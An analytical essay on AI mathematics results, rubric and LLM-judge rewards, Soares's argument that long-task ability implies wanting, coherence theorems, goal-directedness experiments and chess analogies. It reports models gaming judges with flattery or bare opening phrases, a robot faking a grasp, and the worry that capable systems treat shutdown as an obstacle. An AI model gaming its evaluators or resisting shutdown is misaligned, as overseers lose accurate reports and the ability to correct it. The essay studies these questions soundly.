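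On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results. It released the model's work on two of them but withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof and want to be convinced it is correct before they release it. Until then, outsiders cannot judge the claim.

### How far Kruel was right

If Kruel meant that AI could not get far in a field without one definition of winning, he was wrong. Even if half the solutions claimed in October were faulty, a machine would still have solved over a hundred open problems in a subject with no such definition.

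He was partly right about checking, because progress has been very fast on questions where a computer can mark the answer. The evidence doesn't show how much of this progress is due to the checks. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work, but doesn't say how much each contributed to its mathematics. Companies may also have put more effort into mathematics than into other subjects, and improvement is easier to notice where answers are right or wrong.

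AI is making it easier to formalise a skill, a difficulty that Kruel treated as fixed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, describes how quickly models have learned to translate ordinary proofs into Lean. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and experts accepted the result. By November Anthropic could do it in 30 hours. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, it said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. A model that can reliably translate its own proofs can check its work, so it has a criterion of success for problems that no person has formalised.

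The criterion still covers only correctness. Kruel had written about discovering "interesting and useful mathematics", but Lean will accept any theorem with a valid proof, however pointless. Infobae cites several mathematicians who suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions in the October release. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a query about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to choose its own problems, but people still have to decide which answers matter. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while the Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas thought the release had begun a new era.

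### When the checker is a judge

Work in which no part has a checkable answer is a good test of Kruel's argument. Medical advice is close to this, since two doctors may give different answers that are both good. In such cases, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one particular question, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each of them.

Suppose someone asks what to do about sudden chest pain. The rubric might give 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 2 for using plain language. An answer that tells them in plain language to call an ambulance, but doesn't ask how long the pain has lasted, earns 7 points out of 10, so its reward is 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* shows that a verifiable reward is the special case where the only criterion is whether the answer matches the correct one.

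Training with rubrics works to some extent. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 30-billion-parameter model on only about 5,000 examples. Its average score on a set of mostly open-ended tests, many of them about writing, rose by 5.2 points, putting it 2.4 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3, a model more than twenty times its size. Model judges also marked many of these tests, so the model may partly have learned to produce what such judges score highly. A study described in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* combined verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions, and the combination worked better than either alone.

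If Kruel was right about checking, models should improve more slowly where only a judge can mark their answers. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, give mixed evidence. On HealthBench Professional, a set of medical questions that a language model marks, the score rose from 60.5 to 63.4 per cent. On ExploitBench, where the task is to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, it rose from 78.5 to 100. But on DeepSWE, a programming test, it rose only from 72.7 to 74.1, although you can usually check a program by running it. So models don't always improve faster on checkable tasks. A gain of three points may also mean more on one test than on another.

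The judge is the weak point of these methods, because training rewards whatever the judge accepts. Even with human judges, a simulated robot that Christiano and colleagues trained to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to meet some criterion.

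In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model began to exploit individual criteria early in training. The researchers responded by adding a rubric that penalised answers that opened by praising the user's question or included praise of the answer itself. This repair is awkward because somebody has to notice each trick before writing a rule against it.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a cruder trick in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judges were language models that only had to decide whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, which should be much easier than judging medical advice. Some judges accepted a single colon, or the sentence "Let's solve this problem step by step" with nothing after it. The researchers had noticed the fault when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing only short openings like these,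 which the judge kept marking as correct.

The collapsed run supports Kruel's doubts about vague goals, since a judge that couldn't distinguish a solution from an opening phrase produced a useless model. The model that Huang and colleagues trained better illustrates Bensinger's worry. Its writing improved as it learned to flatter, and its scores alone would not have revealed the flattery.

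## Does ability on long tasks bring goals with it?

A long task leaves more time for things to go wrong than a single question does. An engineer who spends three years building a bridge, for example, will meet bad weather, late deliveries and rock where the survey showed clay. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that a machine can't reliably succeed at tasks like this unless it wants things, in a certain sense of "want". He was responding to people who said that language models had turned out not to want much, and that those who had expected goal-driven machines should admit it. Soares pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He considered their lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks to be more or less the same fact.

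If he is right, part of Kruel's position still holds in a modified form. A general system might start with no goal of its own, as a language model seems to, but it would have to acquire goals as it got better at long tasks.

### Soares's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A long task in the real world meets obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that succeeds anyway must keep finding ways round them and steering back towards the same outcome.
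3. A system that keeps steering towards an outcome wants it "in the behaviorist sense".
4. So ability on long tasks and wanting come together.

Soares uses "wanting" to mean having a behavioural goal, not having feelings or any particular internal mechanism. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to say it does, without knowing how it worked.

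He says the connection seems almost tautological to him. The third step is indeed a definition, so the argument depends on the first two. The first step is true of building a bridge but not of every long task. Converting a million similar files to another format takes many steps, but a simple program can do it by repeating the same few. The number of surprises in a task is what matters, and it often increases with the task's length.

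The second step is convincing. An engineer who responded to each late delivery by starting a different bridge would never finish one. Soares also points to humans, who went on finding meals after they had hunted some of their prey to extinction. But the steering needn't come from the model. If a foreman tells each worker what to do next, checks the result, and sends someone back when it's wrong, the workers can forget about the bridge at the end of every shift. Similarly, a simple program can give a language model one step at a time and ask again after each failure. The program and the model together then want the bridge in Soares's sense, even if the model alone doesn't.

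Soares also thinks a system is very unlikely to want exactly what its makers trained it to pursue or asked for, though he says he offers even less argument for this. Like Turner, he uses evolution as his example, and he adds that humans, whom it had selected for passing on their genes, invented birth control. His claim doesn't follow from the four steps. If a system reliably builds the bridges people ask for, it must steer towards those bridges, at least as a means to something else.

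### A dilemma about chess

Soares thinks chess programs fit his view, though they seem to be a counterexample because they plan well and nobody worries about what they want. A program that wins however its opponent plays is reliably steering the game towards checkmate, so it shows some wanting in his sense. Chess also needs longer plans than some other tasks.

A commenter objected that a chess program does nothing to stop someone who turns over the board or refuses to make its moves for it. If the program still wants to win, the commenter argued, then knowing that an AI wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the real world, so we have no reason to care. If the program doesn't want to win, then an AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

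Another commenter replied that the program does want to win, but only within the space it operates in. It receives positions and returns moves, and nothing in its training favours knowing that a physical board exists. The commenter contrasted it with a model that had learned from all of humanity's data, could output any text, and was then trained under extreme pressure never to lose at chess. That model would have much more room to act and might find ways to avoid losing that involve the real world.

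The first commenter expected this training to produce an ordinary chatbot that was very good at chess, unless somebody deliberately rewarded it for threatening its opponents. The second admitted that the example was badly specified, since the model might just refuse to play. A third agreed that refusing is the easiest way never to lose, and recalled a program that paused a game of *Tetris* to avoid losing.

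The reply answers the dilemma fairly well. What a system wants is evidence of how it will behave in whatever world it acts in. A chess engine acts in the world of legal positions, and a system that builds bridges acts in ours. But the dilemma shows that "it wants to win" reveals little on its own, because we also need to know which changes the system will work around. For example, an AI that finds another supplier when the steel is late may do nothing when the city cancels the bridge.

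### Wanting for three years and wanting for good

An engineer may spend three years working around every obstacle to building a bridge, then move abroad to build a tunnel and feel no need to return to the bridge. Building the bridge was still an adopted goal, even though she pursued it for much longer than a game of chess lasts.

Soares's four steps therefore support the conclusion that a system good at long tasks pursues the outcome of each task while the task lasts. They don't support the stronger conclusion that the system has a stable terminal goal that it carries from one task to the next. Kruel's original claim depends on that stronger conclusion, and so do the most familiar stories about AI catastrophe, in which a machine pursues one aim forever.

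In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questioned a picture of advanced AI that seemed to underlie much of the writing on the subject. In this picture, an AI has a single terminal goal that nothing inside it can change. An outermost process, which nostalgebraist called a wrapper, serves this goal and controls when the AI uses each of its abilities.

The wrapper explains little about what such an AI can do. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may play chess well, but only because it also has a routine for winning at chess. The goal itself contains no information about how to play. If these routines account for the AI's abilities, nostalgebraist asked, why must there be a wrapper around them? People can plan, prove theorems and guess what others are thinking, and they use these skills for whatever they currently care about. Their goals change, often with their approval,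 and this didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than other apes.

People often defend the idea of fixed goals by pointing out that an agent would protect the goal it has. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. nostalgebraist accepted that an agent with a fixed goal would want to keep it, but this doesn't explain how an agent would come to have one.

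Bensinger, who had argued with Kruel nine years earlier, tried to explain it with what he took to be Yudkowsky's view. He suggested that goals start out unstable and become more stable as training changes the agent or the agent changes itself, because agents with stable goals are better at getting what they want. He imagined Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice keeps turning a switch on, and the werewolf keeps turning it off. Both waste their effort, so human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. The two might also agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise. Each would be better off if one goal lasted, though they disagree about which.

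This is a good argument about conflicting goals. The engineer's goals don't conflict in this way, because she isn't trying to demolish the bridge while she builds the tunnel. An agent that adopts one goal after another may have no conflict to resolve, and the werewolf example gives it no reason to adopt one goal permanently.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejected the picture more thoroughly. He thinks systems that learn have many different values, which depend on the situation and change as the systems meet new situations. For example, someone with ordinary rules such as "don't steal" and "be nice" may find that they don't help much in choosing a charity. She considers utilitarianism, notices that it would sometimes require her to break her old rules, and then adjusts it, limits it to charity or drops it. Her old values influence which new ones she accepts, but they don't stop her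 from acquiring new ones. Pope expects most systems capable of having values to do something similar.

Pope and Bensinger disagree less than they seem to. Pope also thinks that if the parts of such a system were rational enough, they should agree on a joint policy that looks from outside like pursuing a single utility function. He expects this function to be a compromise among many values, whereas in the paperclip story the system has one simple aim from the start.

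In a follow-up post, nostalgebraist argued that minds with a fixed goal would be so terrible that avoiding them should be a priority. An eight-year-old who loves spaceships may love spacecraft engineering at eighteen and the physics of disordered magnets at thirty. A fixed-goal mind would learn everything the thirty-year-old knows and use it forever to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. Nostalgebraist described the post as more poetic than argumentative. Its main evidence that such minds aren't inevitable is that humans, the only known beings with human-level intelligence, don't have a fixed goal. One commenter thought this missed the real disagreement, which was whether minds with changeable goals would build minds with fixed ones.

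Programs like AlphaZero, which the post also mentions, still play well without the search procedure that was deliberately built around their network. But in the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, search added almost 500 Elo points, so a developer who wanted the strongest possible program would keep the search.

### The fruit trader

A more formal argument for the strong conclusion starts from the idea that a capable agent won't let others exploit it. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out this argument to criticise it.

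Suppose a trader prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. She has an apple. Someone offers her a banana for the apple and a penny, and she accepts. She then pays a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and another to swap the carrot for an apple. She is back to the same apple but three pence poorer, and she would accept the same three trades again. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

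She can avoid it by making her preferences transitive, so that if she prefers carrots to bananas and bananas to apples, she also prefers carrots to apples. Transitivity is one of four conditions, or axioms, in the argument. Completeness requires her to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Independence requires that if she prefers a carrot to a banana, she also prefers a lottery ticket that might win a carrot to an otherwise identical one that might win a banana. Continuity requires, roughly, that she will accept a small enough risk of something bad for the chance of something better.

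Mathematicians have proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as though it were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is calculated like the average value of a bet. A bet that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads and costs £4 if it lands tails is worth 0.5 × £10 − 0.5 × £4, or £3, on average. Expected utility uses numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome instead of pounds, and the agent's own estimate of how likely each outcome is instead of the coin's odds. If capable machines avoid money pumps, and only agents that satisfy the axioms can avoid them, then capable machines will behave as though each had a single utility function.

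### What the theorems leave open

The theorem is sound, but it constrains behaviour very little. Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and Bales shows how this applies to the fruit trader. If she wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, then every trade got her something she wanted, and she was never exploited. One can write such a function for any agent by giving a high value to whatever it does. This includes an agent that builds a bridge until Friday and a tunnel from Monday, so coherence doesn't require a goal that stays the same across tasks.

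We can't predict what an agent will do without assuming something about what its utility function contains. Bales gives the example of a function that adds 1 for every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. An agent with this function would have reasons to stay switched on and to acquire resources, because both would help it win more games. It would have much less reason to do either if it wanted only to win the present game. The prediction depends on the agent wanting unlimited wins, which the axioms don't require.

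Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that, for artificial agents, no money pump supports completeness. To see why this might be so, suppose the trader can't rank a holiday against a piano, or against the same piano with a scratch. She might swap the piano for the holiday and then the holiday for the scratched piano, which would leave her worse off than when she started. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse, even if she still can't compare pianos with holidays. Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is just to predict how an AI will behave, but leaves the question open.

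Bales's own objection to the theorem's premises begins with continuity, because nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate it. The nearest case involves an agent that would pay a penny to avoid some disaster, whether the risk was 10 per cent, one in a million or one in a billion. This may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales also doubts that capable agents will bother to make themselves immune to money pumps. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on the board of a company and must choose between three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Its preferences are circular, like the fruit trader's, although each member's are consistent. Companies face fierce competition, but many still decide by majority vote, presumably because few people can run a money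 pump on them. Those who want to take advantage of a company are more likely to lie to it, threaten it or use their better knowledge of the market.

Checking every preference for consistency with every other also takes computing power that a machine could use to learn about the stock market, which might protect it better from exploitation. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will make AI systems somewhat more consistent, mostly in situations they often meet. That is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that every capable system will come to serve one goal.

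### Whether models use the abilities they have

Since these arguments don't settle the matter, it helps to look at how existing models behave. One difficulty is that a model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply itself. The measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues doesn't distinguish the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them with this score:

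$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{model}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here *R* is how well the task turns out, and 𝔼 is an average over many attempts. "Random" means choosing at random, and "full" means what the model would achieve if it used all its relevant abilities. If the task is to build a tall tower, random choices might give 15 centimetres on average and full use of the model's abilities 18. A model that builds 17 then scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

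In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but the readings were noisy. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2. To find out what each model could do, the researchers separately had it estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 choices of blocks by a builder whose errors were as large as the model's.

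Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and said it should probably take more measurements. It then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested three models each from Google and OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Most of the eight weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that required measuring, their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also nearly the same in a test of whether a model would start again after a half-built tower collapsed. This suggests persistence is a fairly general trait of a model.

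Persistence and ability did not always go together. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a tower almost perfectly from someone else's plan, but they did no better than other models when they also had to make the plan. Soares would see this as one reason such models fail at longer tasks. His view predicts that models that succeed at long tasks will score highly. That is likely, but this study didn't test it, because its tasks usually took under a hundred steps.

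A low score may also come from a simple habit of brevity rather than a weak desire to reach the goal. Developers train models to keep their answers short, and a model with this habit will take fewer measurements. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better, but still not as well as its abilities allowed. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so it can't show whether the model has another goal of its own.

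### Inside a model that finds its way through a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They tested only GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model received a map as text and moved one square at a time towards a marked goal. The maps ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

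Every move the model made on open floors was optimal, but only 67 per cent of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So the model was responding to where the goal was, rather than just favouring moves up or right.

The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it could pursue an instrumental goal. When they removed the door and left the useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its bad moves were towards the key. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests also collected keys it didn't need, but it had picked up the habit from training on the same game. Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B had learned from text about games that keys usually matter.

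To test how well the model's internal numbers represented the map, the researchers trained a probe to predict from them what was on each square. Before the model began to reason, the probe identified about 75 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, perhaps because the internal numbers by then mainly represented the model's next move.

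If the model's internal map of the maze is imprecise, some of its bad moves may be sensible given that map. On average, 58 per cent of its bad moves would have been good on the map that the probe recovered. This is suggestive, but there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good, so many bad moves would fit a slightly wrong map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the true map more often (about 87 per cent) than the recovered one (83 per cent).

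Another probe was used to look for the model's plan. Using the model's internal numbers from after it had reasoned, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time. Using the numbers from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because consecutive steps across a room are often in the same direction. Still, the model seems to contain at least a rough plan.

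The study doesn't establish that the model uses this picture of the goal to choose its moves. When the researchers replaced the model's internal numbers with numbers from a map where the goal was elsewhere, its moves changed only if they replaced the numbers in every layer at once. So there is evidence that GPT-OSS-20B represents the goal, but weaker evidence that it uses that representation when it acts, which it would have to do to have a represented goal in the full sense. Either way, the goal came from the instructions and changed with each map.

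### Preferences that fit together

Evidence for the strong conclusion would have to show something that stays the same when the instructions change. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claim to have found such evidence in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o, which of two they would prefer.

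They asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their formula, the probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is its variance from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish has 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot 84 per cent of the time.

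Larger models fitted this formula better and had fewer circular preferences like those of the fruit trader. In the largest models, preferences were circular in below 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter if a model tossed a coin for each pair. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

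Some of the preferences were unpleasant. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this when asked directly. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their preferences had changed a lot. This finding is the closest to the example of Gandhi and the pill, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

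Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Their results count against the view that a model's stated preferences are just noise, but a consistent ranking does not show that a model has a goal. The networks that imitate Stockfish give each legal move a probability, so their ranking of the moves can never be circular, however badly they play. A model trained on a lot of text about what people like and dislike could rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. The study recorded the preferences that models stated, and did not test whether a model working on an unrelated task would try to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

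### Whether longer tasks make errors more consistent

If a model had a stable goal of its own, one might expect its errors to be in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The title refers to an idea from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently.

They divided errors into two parts:

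$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the model's average answer is right. A model that answers 11 and 13 equally often has an average answer of 12, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 1. The researchers call the share of the error due to variance error-incoherence, which for this last model is 1/5, or 20 per cent.

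The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

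Size had a mixed effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and more incoherent on hard ones, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced their bias faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

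Hägele and colleagues go too far when they infer that future AIs will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue the wrong goal. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model varies less. If total error falls from 40 to 4 and variance from 10 to 3, error-incoherence rises from 25 to 75 per cent. A strong chess engine's rare losses may also be unpredictable, but that isn't evidence that it has stopped trying to win.

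The tests were also unlikely to reveal a hidden goal, because a model with one would usually have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved no serious mistake in the training objective. Where there is one, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable. So their results are mild evidence against a stable wrong goal in the models they tested, but we can infer little from them about models trained on the wrong objective.

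The results are more of a problem for the idea that steadiness comes automatically with long work. Small errors build up over many steps unless something corrects them. One remedy was to average several attempts, which with o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. An engineer can't average several attempts at building a bridge, so a system that does long tasks in the world has to notice and correct its errors as it goes, which is the ability Soares had in mind.

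### A goal for the length of the task

The weak conclusion is well supported, mostly by Soares's argument. The experiments are consistent with it, but none followed a model through days of work, and all used models much weaker than the best of late 2026. Everitt and colleagues also left out models trained to reason at length, because these kept making up the results of their actions. A model such as GPT-6 Astra could score very differently.

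The evidence doesn't support the strong conclusion. The consistent preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found are the best evidence that something persists across tasks, but nobody in these studies tested whether those preferences guide a model's actions. One could test this by giving a model many unrelated long tasks and checking whether its departures from the instructions all served the same end. If a model kept finding reasons to acquire more computing power while planning a bridge, writing a novel and balancing a budget, that would be evidence of a goal it had not been given.

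The weak conclusion still supports some of Soares's worry. He warned that a system skilled at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. It wouldn't need a permanent goal to do this. A machine working for three years to build a bridge could resist being switched off for those three years, unless the goal it had adopted included stopping when told to. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post pointed out that a mind whose goals kept changing would still find most of the same things useful for each goal, such as money and tools.

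## Where the chess analogy holds and where it fails

People use chess to support at least four claims about AI, and it is much better evidence for some than for others. The most modest claim is that machines can do better than people at something that takes thought. Some writers also use chess to show that a machine can steer towards one result through a long series of moves, or to illustrate what it is like to lose to a stronger mind whose moves nobody can foresee. The boldest claim is that general systems will pursue their goals as relentlessly as Stockfish pursues checkmate.

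### Doing better than people

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at the human level, citing board games as part of its evidence. In about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and played better than any person after three days, without training on any human games.

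A MIRI employee who worked on *The Problem* said in reply to *Chess bots do not have goals* that the chess example was there partly to answer people who think AI will never be better than humans at cognitive tasks. The poster doubted that any reasonable person thinks this, but the employee said that MIRI wrote for a general audience, who raise the objection very often. Chess refutes it, because one counterexample is enough to disprove a "never". The employee called such examples "just existence proofs".

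The employee also thought that if an AI can outplay people at a game with a certain number of variables, AIs could plausibly do so one day at a game with a hundred times as many. That may be true, but chess doesn't prove it, since most tasks, such as running a school, differ from chess in more than the number of variables.

*The Problem* goes too far when it suggests that AI spends little or no time at the level of top professionals before passing them. A commenter objected that this was false for chess, and true for Go only by a carefully chosen standard. Someone else conceded that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic". The history of chess supports the commenter. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game in 1988, nine years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match.

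*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that a machine can also beat everyone without understanding every position better than people do. In some blocked positions, a good player can see that neither side will ever make progress, while an engine keeps reporting a large advantage. Such positions are too rare to keep the player from losing to the engine.

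The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised a different inference from chess in her 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. People described Deep Blue, and later the quiz-playing program Watson, as steps towards general intelligence. Mitchell thinks this wrongly assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any progress on narrow intelligence is progress towards general intelligence. She repeats a joke that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited to his brother, that by this reasoning the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

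Mitchell was right about skill at chess, since no chess engine has become a general system. The existing general models started from predicting text and were mostly bad at chess. Her criticism applies less well to methods, because companies now train models to reason partly through reinforcement learning, which also trained AlphaZero. Her criticism doesn't affect the existence proof, which requires only that machines beat people at one task.

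### Steering towards one result

*The Problem* also uses Stockfish as an example of goal-oriented behaviour, in the sense of persistently changing the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy. If an opponent blocks its plan, it immediately finds another, and it prepares for obstacles before they appear. MIRI adds that none of this requires human-like desires.

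The MIRI employee pointed out that chess programs pursue a win coherently through games with many turns. This is another existence proof, against people who think AI could never keep to one goal for long. But every obstacle in those games is a legal chess move, so chess doesn't show that a machine can keep to a goal when it doesn't know in advance what kinds of obstacle to expect.

The employee says chess programs are safe because they aren't very general, or in other words because they can do so few things. Chess has fewer than 2,000 possible moves, even counting every way a piece can travel from one square to another. Someone could list them all and check that none would hurt anyone, which is impossible for a system that can write any text or run any program.

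The post's author replied that what matters is how narrow the training is. A language model trained to play chess might get good at it, but the author expected that its other behaviour would show no desire to win, because the training would not reward one. This may be right, but it gives a weaker kind of safety. A chess engine can only choose from a short list of harmless moves, which protects people whatever its goal, while narrow training only gives them a reason to expect that a model won't try anything else.

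### Losing without seeing how

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared predicting that Kasparov will win, without being able to predict his moves, to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but can confidently predict the destination, because he knows that his friend knows the way and wants him to catch the flight.

A commenter replied that people can also predict where a pinball will end up, but physics alone is enough for that, as it is for a volcano. Another commenter saw nothing strange here, since anyone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

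The thermostat is a good comparison because it also shows when such predictions fail. If the heater is too weak for a hard winter, the room will be cold however well the thermostat works. Likewise, the stronger player in a chess game can start with too few pieces to win. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes how its writer, an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100, tried to find out how few by playing Stockfish 14 with some of the engine's pieces removed.

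When Stockfish played without its queen, the amateur lost only one game in ten. The amateur avoided big mistakes and exchanged pieces whenever possible, until the extra queen decided the game. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook, it won about twenty games in a row before the amateur managed a draw, and the amateur needed about thirty more games to win one. The writer concluded that people with a large enough advantage in resources might defeat an AI much more intelligent than they are.

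Later reviewers of the post thought that LeelaQueenOdds had badly undermined this result. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by the end of 2025 a person needed nearly the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against it in fast games, so the amateur would have had almost no chance. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook, and drew the match when it played without its queen.

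One explanation for why Stockfish did so badly is that it had little exposure to positions where it was a queen down. Another is that its search scores each move against the opponent's best replies, so it doesn't set traps that a perfect player would avoid. Joshi (2025) tested a change to Leela's search in *Search-contempt* that is relevant to the second explanation.

Suppose a trap wins if the opponent makes a natural mistake and loses otherwise. After a brief look, the search gives the mistake a 40 per cent share of the opponent's replies. An ordinary search then looks further, discovers that the mistake loses, and gives it less and less weight, until the trap seems worthless. Joshi's version freezes the opponent's shares after the brief look. The trap keeps its 40 per cent chance of working, and the program spends the rest of its effort on its own moves. These were the results at queen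 odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, the ordinary program won less often the more it searched, because the extra search improved its play against a perfect opponent rather than the imperfect one it faced. Assumptions about the opponent therefore matter a great deal, and so does whether the position is familiar. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that ordinary Leela networks played worse the more pieces they were missing. They seemed to "hallucinate" the absent bishops and neglected pawns that had become weak without them.

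The handicap still matters. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a challenge that year in which Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. At the slower of the two speeds, masters and grandmasters played over 400 games against it, and only one player, Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Wins against Leela took over 70 moves on average.

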